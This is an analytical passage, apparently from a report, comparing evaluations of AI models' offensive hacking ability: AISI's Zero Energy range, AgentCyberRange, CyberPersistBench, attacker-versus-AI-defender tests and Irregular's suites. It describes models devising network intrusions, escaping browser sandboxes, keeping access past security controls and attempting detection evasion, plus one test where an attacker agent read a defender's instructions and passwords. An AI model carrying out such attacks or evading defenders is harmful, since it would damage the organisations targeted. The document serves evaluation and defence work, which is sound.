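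OpenAI had rated both GPT-6.2 models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework for dangerous abilities. One criterion is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. AISI says its results support the rating. The results are strong evidence that the Astra models can devise new attacks, but weaker evidence that they can carry out attacks end to end, because their head start included some of the initial access.

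### A network with nobody watching

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team monitoring the network and responding to attacks. AISI says the test does not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm on a live network. A typical attack lasted more than 15 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and nearly two days for GPT-6 Astra. That would have given a security team a long time to notice the attack, although a model has no reason to avoid detection when no one is monitoring the network.

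The other simplifications could distort the results in either direction. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks, so it gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search. It has no cloud systems, which removes some possible targets and defences. It also has no real users. An attacker on a working network could deceive an employee or hide among ordinary activity, but could also be caught if an employee reported something odd.

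AISI turned off internet access for the whole test, which probably made the task harder and may help explain why the models built their own tools.

### Why AISI calls the result a floor

Despite these limits, AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" and believes the models can probably do more than the results show. A model that succeeds in every run has shown that it can do at least what the range requires, but the range has no harder tasks that would show where the model fails.

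Earlier results support this reasoning. On The Last Ones, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and expected it to do better with more. A model that fails under such a limit may still be able to succeed, whereas a successful attack is hard to explain without the necessary ability.

However, a floor on what a model can do in the range is not a floor on its success against real companies. In the notation used earlier, the result shows that p(m, e, b, s) is high when e is Zero Energy, with its accidental head start and no defenders. Real-world ability, R(m), averages over other networks. It could be much lower than the score on Zero Energy if most of those networks had alert security teams that quickly expelled the attacker, or just as high if most were neglected and poorly monitored.

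AISI can therefore call the result a floor without contradicting its warning that the result does not show what would happen on a live network. The two statements conflict only if a reader takes "floor" to mean that the models would break into at least that share of real companies.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

The NCSC responded on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that the progress of AI models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' news report on the warning, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), says the NCSC considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

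The NCSC said the test was not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", but thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks. It was most concerned about those that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme for basic protections, or the more detailed Cyber Assessment Framework.

This is a reasonable extrapolation, since a model that can get through good security controls should often get through weaker ones, but it depends on how similar the real networks are to the range in other respects. A company with poor controls but strict limits on what outsiders can reach might be harder to enter than Zero Energy was with its misconfiguration.

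The NCSC also thought such attacks would probably be detectable. Zero Energy didn't test this, because the range had no security team to detect them. Detection would help only if someone responded in time.

Its advice was mostly familiar. Organisations should remove systems from the internet where possible, replace old systems that they can't update or monitor, and install security updates on the rest "within hours (rather than days)". Two models had defeated a network that followed many standard precautions, but the test largely bypassed the boundary between the internet and the internal network, where much of this advice applies. The result is therefore not evidence that strengthening the boundary would be useless.

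A month earlier, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had explained the danger differently, blaming long-tolerated vulnerabilities rather than new attack methods invented by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the growing number of vulnerabilities that AI was helping to find. The original research on Zero Energy suggests that AI can now also find new ways through a network that lacks such obvious weaknesses. Horne's explanation may still describe most attacks, since attackers who can choose their targets have little reason to pick hardened ones.

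The NCSC expects models that anyone can download to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. AISI found that such models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. If the same gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, a comparable downloadable model would appear between March and June 2027. This estimate is uncertain because AISI measured the gap using models much weaker than Astra and warned that downloadable models might not reproduce the more recent jumps in ability.

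## Experiments that change one feature of the environment

The Last Ones and Zero Energy differ in their security controls, their planted weaknesses and the access they give an agent at the start, so scores on the two ranges can't show how much any one feature matters. Several recent studies come closer to measuring this by giving the same agent the same targets and changing only one thing: what the agent knows, what defenses it faces, or how long it may run.

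### What the agent knows

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in two parts. The first contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. Of these, 56 were public knowledge, 18 were undisclosed, and the researchers planted the other 36. The second part has eight company-style networks with 156 internal machines, of which 43 belong to an attack route and the rest are decoys or background services. An agent could take up to 150 steps on a web task and 500 on a network, with a two-hour limit on each.

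Each level of hints adds to the one before:

| Level | Web applications | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The application's address | The entry point's address |
| 1 | Which pages are vulnerable | The layout of the network |
| 2 | The type of each vulnerability | Specific weaknesses, and clues such as where to find leaked passwords |

Six models attempted every task three times at each level. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and the others ran in Claude Code or their developers' own coding agents. The table gives average success rates as percentages.

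| Model | Web, level 0 | Web, level 1 | Web, level 2 | Network, level 0 | Network, level 1 | Network, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 32.5 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 30.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 16.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
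| Kimi K2.6 | 3.0 | 12.1 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 13.0 |

Telling GPT-5.5 which pages were vulnerable doubled its success on the web tasks, while also telling it the type of vulnerability made almost no difference. Its main difficulty was apparently finding the right page. Without hints, it found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions away from the starting page, but 11% of those six away.

In the networks, a map barely improved any model's score. All six models did better when they knew the specific weaknesses, and Opus 4.7 doubled its level 0 score. A map shows an agent which machines it could reach, but not which of the roughly 20 are worth attacking. Liu and colleagues found that agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness. In one network, agents broke into a company wiki but never searched it thoroughly for the passwords they needed next.

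The differences between levels are uncertain because results varied widely from run to run. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found 31 different web vulnerabilities across three attempts but averaged fewer than 18 per attempt. It found 14 of the 31 only once, and the totals imply that it found five in all three attempts. The network percentages are consistent with 41 possible successes, so GPT-5.5's improvement from level 0 to level 2 amounts to about six more successes per attempt. Opus 4.7's lower score with a map may also be due to chance.

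The design isolates the effect of information fairly well, since only the hints changed while the model, tools and step limits stayed the same. But the second level of network hints combines several kinds of help, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them. Liu and colleagues also excluded 12 network runs in which Opus 4.7 refused to continue for safety reasons, so the model's scores don't reflect those refusals.

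Scoring against a fixed answer key can also understate an agent's ability. In the web tasks, an agent scored only if it exploited a vulnerability on a page in the researchers' list, so agents earned no points for the other real vulnerabilities they found. For example, GPT-5.5 got no credit for discovering a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for running AI image generators, that let an attacker write files outside the intended folder. Agents also earned no points for the new flaws they found on CyberGym.

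The answer key may also exaggerate the effect of hints. Hints can lead an agent to spend more of its limited steps on listed vulnerabilities and fewer on unlisted ones, so its score can rise even if it finds no more vulnerabilities in total. The network tasks largely avoid this problem because an agent proves it has taken over a machine by leaving a file there, regardless of how it got in.

In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on many more networks. They assembled 287 attack routes, each through three vulnerable machines, and built every route into four networks of different sizes. Given only an entry address and an objective, the model Kimi-K3 completed 15.4% of the attacks. Knowing the network's layout raised this to 20.1%, and knowing the target services, their vulnerabilities and any necessary passwords raised it to 55.7%. The other three models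 showed the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest, went from 4.5% to 6.6% and then 23.5%.

The two studies agree, which is good evidence that knowing specific weaknesses helps current agents much more than a map does. But finding weaknesses may not be their only difficulty. The vulnerabilities in Jiang and colleagues' networks were all public, so naming one may have reminded a model of an attack it had seen in training. Even with full information, Kimi-K3 failed to complete about a quarter of the attacks in which it had taken control of the first machine.

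The same experiment measured the effect of network size. The smallest version of each network had about 7 visible machines and the largest about 50, but the route through the network stayed the same. Kimi-K3's success rate fell from 60.8% to 50.2%, and the other models also lost about 10 percentage points. The median number of tool calls increased more than the failures did, rising by 51% to 74%. Each model attempted each version only once, but averaging over 287 routes makes the trend fairly reliable.

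The 10-point loss probably understates how much network size would matter to an outsider. The agents already knew which services to attack, so they could ignore most of the extra machines. An agent with only an entry address would have to search through them. However, the one-hour limit may have inflated the loss. Kimi-K3's median run on the largest networks took 57 minutes, so some of its failures there may have come from running out of time.

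### What opposes the agent

*CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of defended and undefended targets, using fixed protections. It gave agents limited access to a machine and tested whether they could keep that access through password changes, restarts and other disruptions. Five models attempted the same 128 tasks, first with the machine's built-in security controls off, then with them on. These controls included rules that accept only digitally signed software. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

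| Model | Solved with controls off | Solved with controls on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 14 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43 | 11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24 | 7 |

Success rates fell by 13 to 30 percentage points, but every model lost between 67% and 74% of its successes. For this stage of an attack, these models would look three to four times as successful in a test without the controls as in a test with them. The agents often treated a blocked action as an ordinary error and repeated it with small changes. Chen and colleagues call the controls active defences, but the controls follow fixed rules, and nobody investigates the intrusion.

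*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) added defenders that respond to the attacker. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended test. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model designed to run on an organisation's own computers. Alias2-mini apparently comes from Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work. The attacks took place on MHBench, an open test platform, with a one-hour limit, and on two commercial ranges with no time limit.

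The study's headline figures are success rates of 41% to 100% without defenders and 0% to 55% with them. These are not before-and-after results for the same networks. The 41% is the share of flags that Opus 4.6 captured across eight MHBench networks, but only two of the eight also had tests with defenders. The matched comparisons are more informative:

| Network | Defender | Result without a defender | Result with a defender |
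|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | Either model, on one machine | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 flags |
| MHBench, 6 machines | Either model, covering every machine | 6 of 6 flags | None |
| MHBench, 30 machines | Either model, on one machine | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 flags |
| MHBench, 30 machines | Either model, covering every machine | 20 of 30 flags | None |
| Commercial, one company | Opus 4.6 | 11 of 13 machines | 6 of 13 machines |
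| Commercial, one company | Alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines | 11 of 13 machines |
| Commercial, two organisations | Either model | 16 machines | None |

Several defended results exceed 55%. With a defender on only one machine in the larger MHBench network, the attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags, because it could use the same weakness on other machines. On the one-company network, the same number of machines were lost with or without alias2-mini. A fair range for the defended results is therefore 0% to 85%.

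Some of the attackers' zero scores overstate how well the defenders did. In the larger MHBench network, the defenders that covered every machine blocked so much traffic that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe every server as unreachable, which means the company's customers couldn't have used them either. The scoring ignored this because it counted only what the attacker captured. Nyberg and colleagues' scoring, which penalised lost services, ranked some defenders below having no defender at all.

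The two-organisation result also compares tests of different lengths. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over five sessions to take 16 machines. With a defender, it took none, but those tests lasted less than seven hours. In the first undefended session, which lasted just over four hours, the attacker took only three machines, so it is fairer to compare none with three than with 16.

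Opus 4.6 contributed more to that result than Alias2-mini did. Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later, and the attacker spent the next six hours failing to get around the block. Alias2-mini put firewall rules on its own machine rather than on the network's firewalls, and it never detected the attack. Strong passwords and login limits already in place stopped the attacker instead.

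On the one-company network, Opus 4.6 as defender lengthened the attack from about four hours to 12, but the attacker still gained control of the system that manages the company's accounts. Opus 4.6 had changed the account passwords but left a factory password on the monitoring system, whose logs contained one of the new passwords. A test that counted only complete takeovers would miss the delay of about eight hours, which could give a real security team time to respond.

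Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report a single run for most of these conditions, and they acknowledge that defenders' behaviour varies enough to need repeated tests. Their results show that a responding defender can stop a capable agent or greatly delay it, but not how often this would happen.

It is also unclear how well AI defenders stand in for human security teams. The defenders had administrator access throughout the network, or at least on their own machines, and didn't have to keep services available. On the commercial ranges, they also had a 30-minute head start. A human team usually knows its own network too, but it has to distinguish an attack from employees' ordinary activity and can't cut off every server to be safe. These differences could make an AI defender look more effective than a human team would be. The attacker's behaviour could have the same effect, because Opus 4.6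 produced a lot of conspicuous activity despite instructions to be stealthy.

Human defenders might also do better. Alias2-mini locked itself out of the one-company network after four hours, a mistake an experienced team could probably have avoided or reversed. In Nyberg and colleagues' small experiment, people outscored every automated defender that took any action.

Putting two agents in one environment can distort results in new ways. In an early test, the attacker and defender ran from the same machine, so the attacker found and read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords. Its success therefore partly reflected a mistake in the test setup. The researchers later separated the agents.

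### How long the agent may run

Token budgets are the easiest feature to isolate because one long run also shows the result under every shorter limit, as in McFadyen and colleagues' hacking runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends the same kind of comparison. A weakness of this method is that an agent that knew it had a small budget might have used its tokens more efficiently.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments that AISI and Irregular ran on subsets of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks with the 50-million-token limit but not with a 10-million-token limit. Models released in November 2025 gained more from larger budgets than older models did.

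AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. If S(b) is the success rate with a budget of b tokens, then

S(2b) ≈ S(b) + k

where k is the gain from one doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and could reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so k is about 5.4 points. A further gain of that size would require another 50 million tokens.

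This pattern can explain the diminishing returns that *CyberGym-E2E* reports. Raising the time limit from 30 minutes to 60 helped substantially, but raising it from 60 to 90 helped less. The first change doubles the limit, while the second is only about 0.58 of a doubling. Even if every doubling helped equally, the second gain would be little more than half the first.

More attempts are not always a good substitute for longer ones. In *CyberGym-E2E*, agents that failed a task usually failed it again unless they received feedback, because they repeated similar mistakes. Estimates that treat attempts as independent, such as the earlier figure of an 83% chance of success in five attempts on The Last Ones, may therefore be too high.

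The benefit of a larger token budget also depends on the task. *Beyond Success Rate* found that larger budgets helped on Cybench, though unevenly, but did not meaningfully improve results on BOTS v1, a benchmark for defenders. An agent solving a hacking puzzle can use extra tokens to explore and recover from errors, which may be less useful when the task is to interpret a fixed set of logs.

Many attackers could realistically afford larger budgets. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the token limit is so low that few runs succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then increases again when most of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. McFadyen and colleagues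 note that results at low budgets are also useful because they indicate what poorly funded attackers could do.

The token cap that AISI uses to compare time horizons understates ability because it affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the tokens an agent needs for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Suppose an agent needs a million tokens for each hour of human work. With a cap of 2.5 million, it can finish a two-hour task but not a four-hour one, even if it has the necessary skills.

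Raising the cap from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the estimated time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. This sevenfold increase is smaller than the roughly 20-fold increase expected if tokens had been the only limit, which suggests that the models also lacked some of the skills that longer tasks require. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in AISI's earlier analysis took 12 hours.

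The cap also makes progress between model generations look smaller than it is. AISI found that time horizons for models released over the past year grew about 60% faster when it measured them at 50 million tokens. That would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

The effect of the token budget is not perfectly isolated either. To make long runs possible, AISI used software that condensed an agent's history when it grew too long. AISI says it can't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. An agent with the same number of tokens but a worse memory might gain much less.

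### Why the effects can't be multiplied

The measured effects differ greatly in size:

| Change | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hints on web tasks, GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 33.0% | 2.1 |
| Full hints in networks, GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 46.3% | 1.5 |
| Full information in networks, Kimi-K3 | 15.4% | 55.7% | 3.6 |
| About 43 more machines, Kimi-K3 | 60.8% | 50.2% | 0.8 |
| Built-in controls on, GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.6% | 13.3% | 0.3 |
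| AI defender covering 30 machines, Opus 4.6 | 66.7% | 0% | 0 |
| 20 times as many tokens, best models on AISI's tasks | 2 hours | 14 hours | 7 |

These ratios can't be multiplied together to convert a test score into an estimate for real networks. Kimi-K3's ratio of 3.6 would turn a 60% success rate into 216%, and the defender's ratio of zero would make the estimate zero whatever the other ratios were. The ratio for tokens doesn't describe a success rate.

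The ratios also depend on each model's starting success rate. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, adding machines lowered the success rates of Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.6 Luna by about 10 percentage points each, which was 17% of Kimi-K3's successes and 34% of Luna's. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the models lost similar shares of their successes but very different numbers of points, so neither a fixed ratio nor a fixed number of points would describe both experiments.

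Even with better measurements, multiplication would be valid only if the features acted independently. A defender, for example, would have to remove the same share of successes whether or not the agent had hints:

p(hints, defender) / p(hints, no defender) = p(no hints, defender) / p(no hints, no defender)

Here p is the chance of success under each pair of conditions. The two sides are unlikely to be equal. Hints shorten an attack, so an agent that has them may finish before the defender reacts. Hints also save tokens, so a larger budget is less necessary. A budget that lasts 15 hours helps much less if a defender blocks the agent after 48 minutes.

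Measuring these interactions would require testing the same agent under every combination of conditions. Two levels each of information, opposition and budget would mean eight sets of runs, each with enough repetitions to distinguish real effects from chance. Jiang and colleagues ran every combination of information and network size, but their main results give the effect of size only for agents with full information. Researchers have not measured the effects of other features, including the accidental head start on Zero Energy.

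## The same models scored in different environments

Irregular worked with OpenAI to run two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, on the same three suites. The models stayed the same from suite to suite, but the size of Astra's lead varied enormously. Irregular divides its 22 isolated tasks into three groups:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
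| Isolated tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber: real software and devices | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

Astra's success rate was about 2.2 times Sol's on the multi-stage scenarios and 2.5 times on FrontierCyber, but only 1.06 times on the isolated network tasks.

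### Why the easiest tasks hide the gain

Sol succeeded in 94% of its attempts at the network tasks, so Astra could improve on that by at most six percentage points. The order of the suites reverses if improvement is measured by the reduction in failures. Astra eliminated all of Sol's failures on the network tasks, 44% on the scenarios and 27% on FrontierCyber.

Odds, meaning the number of successes for each failure, avoid some of this problem. If the success rate is p, then

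odds = p / (1 − p)

On the scenarios, Sol's odds were 0.37 (0.27/0.73) and Astra's were 1.44 (0.59/0.41), which is 3.9 times as high. On FrontierCyber, Astra's odds were 3.5 times Sol's. A similar increase in odds on the network tasks would have raised Sol's 94% to about 98%, so the small gain there is compatible with an improvement as large as on the harder suites. The comparison is rough because the scenario figures average repeated attempts, while the FrontierCyber figures count challenges solved.

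Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best models scored near zero on the hardest isolated tasks until mid-2025, but about 60% by late that year. Better scaffolds contributed to that rise, so the models may have improved less than the scores did.

Astra's results also show that the network tasks leave out much of what a scenario requires. Astra never failed those tasks, but it finished 59% of its scenario attempts. If a scenario were only a series of such tasks, Astra would have finished every attempt.

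The flat score for avoiding detection needs a different explanation, because both models had plenty of room to improve. Astra solved 20 of the 22 isolated tasks at least once and never failed in the other two groups, so the two it never solved must have been about avoiding detection. It probably lacked a skill they needed, in which case more attempts would not have helped much.

This could matter a great deal on a monitored network. If an attack consisted of one network task and one task of avoiding detection, with independent chances of success, Sol would complete it 48% of the time and Astra 52%. That improvement is about as small as the one on the easiest tasks.

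### How attack trees structure a scenario

CyScenarioBench uses attack trees to record how the steps of a scenario depend on one another. Irregular starts from a real incident, identifies the decisions the attackers made and the constraints they faced, and turns these into a tree. It then builds a new environment around the tree, so that a model can't rely on having read about the original attack. Each step has labels for the skills it requires and the conditions that must be met first.

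Suppose an agent has to read a payroll database. It needs a connection to the database server and either an administrator's password or a flaw in the database software. An agent that has the password but no connection might try to log in again and again. Evaluators can tell from the tree that the logins fail because the agent has no connection, not because the password is wrong. They can also identify an agent that follows a branch to a dead end, or one that acts as if it controls a machine it never captured.

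Irregular distinguishes three levels of evaluation. A task covers a single skill, a path covers one branch of a tree, and a campaign covers a full attack with several possible routes. The 27% and 59% don't include credit for partial progress because the benchmark's score, according to Epoch AI, is the share of runs a model completes in full. A model that always stopped one step short would score zero, even though the tree would show how far it got.

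A tree can mislead evaluators if an agent finds a route that the tree's builders missed. One of Irregular's measures is how far an agent departs from the best decisions, so an inventive agent might score worse on it than one that followed the expected path. The score for completed runs avoids this problem as long as evaluators check only the outcome.

Some scenarios include features that AISI's ranges lacked, such as simulated employees whom an agent can try to deceive, and monitoring tools that react to the attacker. Irregular concedes that these scenarios still can't reproduce a working organisation, and that its measurements of how errors build up over a long attack are coarse.

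Difficulty also depends on length. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes how the company rates a scenario before testing any model on it:

D = P/5 + ln(Σ e^(sᵢ) − (n − 1))

Here D is the scenario's difficulty, P is the difficulty of planning and coordinating it, sᵢ is the difficulty of step i, and n is the number of steps. The hardest steps contribute most to the sum, but many easy steps can also raise it. Ten steps that each score 3.0 give a total of about 5.3 before the planning term is included. A newcomer to security research could usually solve a challenge that scores 3.0, but a challenge that scores 5.3 usually needs an experienced researcher.

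These ratings describe how hard a scenario would be for people, so they don't predict a model's success rate. A model may succeed at some expert work and still fail partway through a long series of simple steps.

### Real software with no planted flaw

FrontierCyber's difficulty ratings are predictions too, and the models' results don't closely match them. Irregular sorts challenges into four difficulty bands before any model attempts them, using features such as how much scrutiny the software has received and how many steps an attack is likely to need.

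| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The difficulty bands therefore don't show that Astra has reached a particular level. Irregular expects some predictions to be wrong, so it recommends judging a model by the whole suite.

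The unsolved Elite band leaves room to measure future models. Irregular also looks for partial progress. On one phone, for example, it installed an app with a distinctive name that a web browser should not be able to learn. If the name appeared in a model's reasoning, the model had probably got past the browser's restrictions, even if it didn't reach its goal. The published comparison of Sol and Astra covers only complete solutions.

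Some FrontierCyber challenges use older software with a known vulnerability, which the model must turn into a working attack, so Astra's 38% also doesn't measure how often it discovers new flaws. Astra did find several previously unknown flaws during the evaluation. One was in a widely used database system and let an attacker run commands on the server. Another let a phone app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them.

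Timing can also affect a comparison. Irregular fixes the challenges and software versions in what it calls a snapshot, but warns that scores from June and September are not comparable even on the same snapshot. A flaw that was unknown in June may be public by September, which makes the challenge easier. Sol and Astra were scored on the same snapshot, but Irregular does not give the dates of their runs.

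Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. When the model broke a browser's JavaScript engine, for instance, the browser's content sandbox was off. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests led by human experts, Astra escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's access to full control.

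The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Irregular and OpenAI may have used different targets and meant different things by "hardened", and experts who know where a browser tends to be weak might set up a more productive test. OpenAI's result shows that a sandbox would not always have stopped Astra, but OpenAI does not report how many attempts failed, so the model's success rate is unknown.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers were in Astra's training data, so the company built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra still far outperformed Sol on this test, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

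### GPT-5.5 on isolated tasks and networks

Several evaluators have tested GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. The table combines figures from AISI with Liu and colleagues' results from runs without hints on their AgentCyberRange networks.

| | AISI's longest isolated tasks | The Last Ones | AgentCyberRange networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 2.5 million tokens | 100 million tokens | 500 steps and two hours |
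| Starting point | A self-contained task | Inside the network | An entry point's address |
| What counts as success | Solving the task | Taking over the whole network | Taking over each target machine |
| GPT-5.5's result | 100% on five of six tasks | 3 of 10 attempts | 31.7% |

The 70-point difference between 100% on the isolated tasks and 30% on The Last Ones doesn't measure the effect of a network's added realism alone, because the token limits and scoring also differed. AISI allowed 40 times as many tokens on The Last Ones, so the network result would probably have been even lower under the limit it used for the isolated tasks. The result on The Last Ones also counts only complete takeovers.

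The near match between the two network results is also a coincidence. Liu and colleagues gave credit for each machine, and with partial credit GPT-5.5's score on The Last Ones would be much higher. It averaged around 22 of the 32 steps, or about 69%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. By that measure, it got more than twice as far on AISI's network as on the others. But on AISI's network it started with a foothold and had no two-hour limit, so we can't tell from this comparison which networks were harder.

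The scaffolds also differed. AISI used a simple one for its isolated tasks, while Liu and colleagues used Codex, which may have helped the model keep track of a long attack. To isolate the effect of the environment, researchers would have to run GPT-5.5 on all three tests with the same scaffold and token budget, and report both partial and complete success.

The ranking of models may carry over from one test to another better than their scores do. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 on AISI's expert tasks (71.4% to 48.6%), AgentCyberRange's networks (31.7% to 15.0%) and AgentCyberRange's web applications (16.1% to 14.5%). Its success rate ranged from 1.1 to 2.1 times that of Opus 4.7.

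### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

Even the ranking of two models is unreliable when their scores are close. In AISI's first comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert tasks and Claude Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, but Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones three times and GPT-5.5 twice. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the same figures.

Both leads are weak evidence of a difference in ability. The four expert scores that AISI published for GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 are all consistent with 105 attempts per model, such as 21 tasks with five attempts each. If that was the total, GPT-5.5 was ahead by three successes. On the range, if two models each had a 25% chance of success and made ten attempts, their numbers of complete attempts would differ by at least one about 80% of the time.

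AISI reported a higher expert score for Mythos Preview, 73%, in April, when it tested the model alone. Neither The Decoder nor Digital Watch explains the change to 68.6%. Over 105 attempts, the difference would be about five successes, which could come from a new set of runs or a small change to the tasks. With the April score, Mythos Preview would have ranked above GPT-5.5 on the expert tasks as well.

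The range results changed too. In its later analysis, AISI credits GPT-5.5 with three complete attempts instead of two, which ties it with the first version of Mythos Preview. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed six. GPT-5.5 therefore looks slightly behind Mythos Preview, level with it or far behind it, depending on which pair of results someone quotes.

Epoch AI thinks this mix of versions explains much of the public disagreement about the two models. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that performed about as well as GPT-5.5, not the stronger version Anthropic released in April. Many of the benchmarks in the first comparisons were also close to saturated.

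To get around these problems, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. It estimated that the April version was seven months ahead of the trend in AI hacking ability (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better at writing exploits. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from newer tests that neither model had saturated, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

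The index depends on which benchmarks go into it. Most of them measure exploit writing, so a model that was better at staying hidden or planning a long attack would score only slightly higher. The scoring rules also vary. Some benchmarks use a model's average success rate, while others count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts worked. A model with erratic results can therefore look better on some parts of the index than on others.

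### Booz Allen's planted and genuine flaws

The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models on both vulnerability research and a network attack. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) combines the two results in a Cyber Weapon Index:

Index = (vulnerability research score + attack progress score) / 2

In the vulnerability research test, models examined two compiled programs without their source code. Models from both countries scored near the maximum on a small program in which Booz Allen had planted a flaw. The other program was a large software library of a widely used type, with a real flaw that nobody had published. Booz Allen reports that all nine frontier models it tested on this flaw scored zero, including one that analysed the right part of the library but dismissed it as safe.

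The contrast suggests that tests with planted flaws can greatly overstate a model's ability to find real ones. But the genuine flaw was also subtler and in a much larger program, and there was only one flaw of each kind, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from planting. Planting a similar flaw in the large library would have been a better comparison.

Booz Allen's account is also inconsistent. Just after giving the nine zeros, the company says that Anthropic's frontier models identified the real flaw and that Claude Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* suggests that the zeros describe how the models were scored, not what happened in every attempt. Eight of the 18 models also have an overall vulnerability research score of zero, which is hard to reconcile with near-perfect results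 on the planted flaw.

Newer models have found unknown flaws, as Astra did in both Irregular's and OpenAI's tests, so the nine zeros no longer reflect what the best models can do. The zeros may also matter less for ordinary crime than they appear to. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that opportunistic attackers have little need for unknown flaws because vulnerabilities that are years old still work. The planted flaw could be a more relevant test of how much a model would help those attackers.

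The attack progress score depended on where the model started. With an employee's stolen credentials, Claude Mythos took full control of the network in every attempt. Three other models also took full control at least once. When the models had to break in without credentials, only Mythos took over the network. A test run only with stolen credentials would have made the four models look more alike.

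Booz Allen awards points for each stage of an attack, which can also make models look more alike than they do under Irregular's scoring. The CyScenarioBench figures below come from Irregular and Epoch AI.

| Model | CyScenarioBench, runs completed | Booz Allen, attack progress score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% | 86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% | 50 |

Both tests ranked the models in the same order, but Sol completed 63% more scenarios than Opus 4.8 and scored only 6% higher on attack progress.

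### What the scaffold changed

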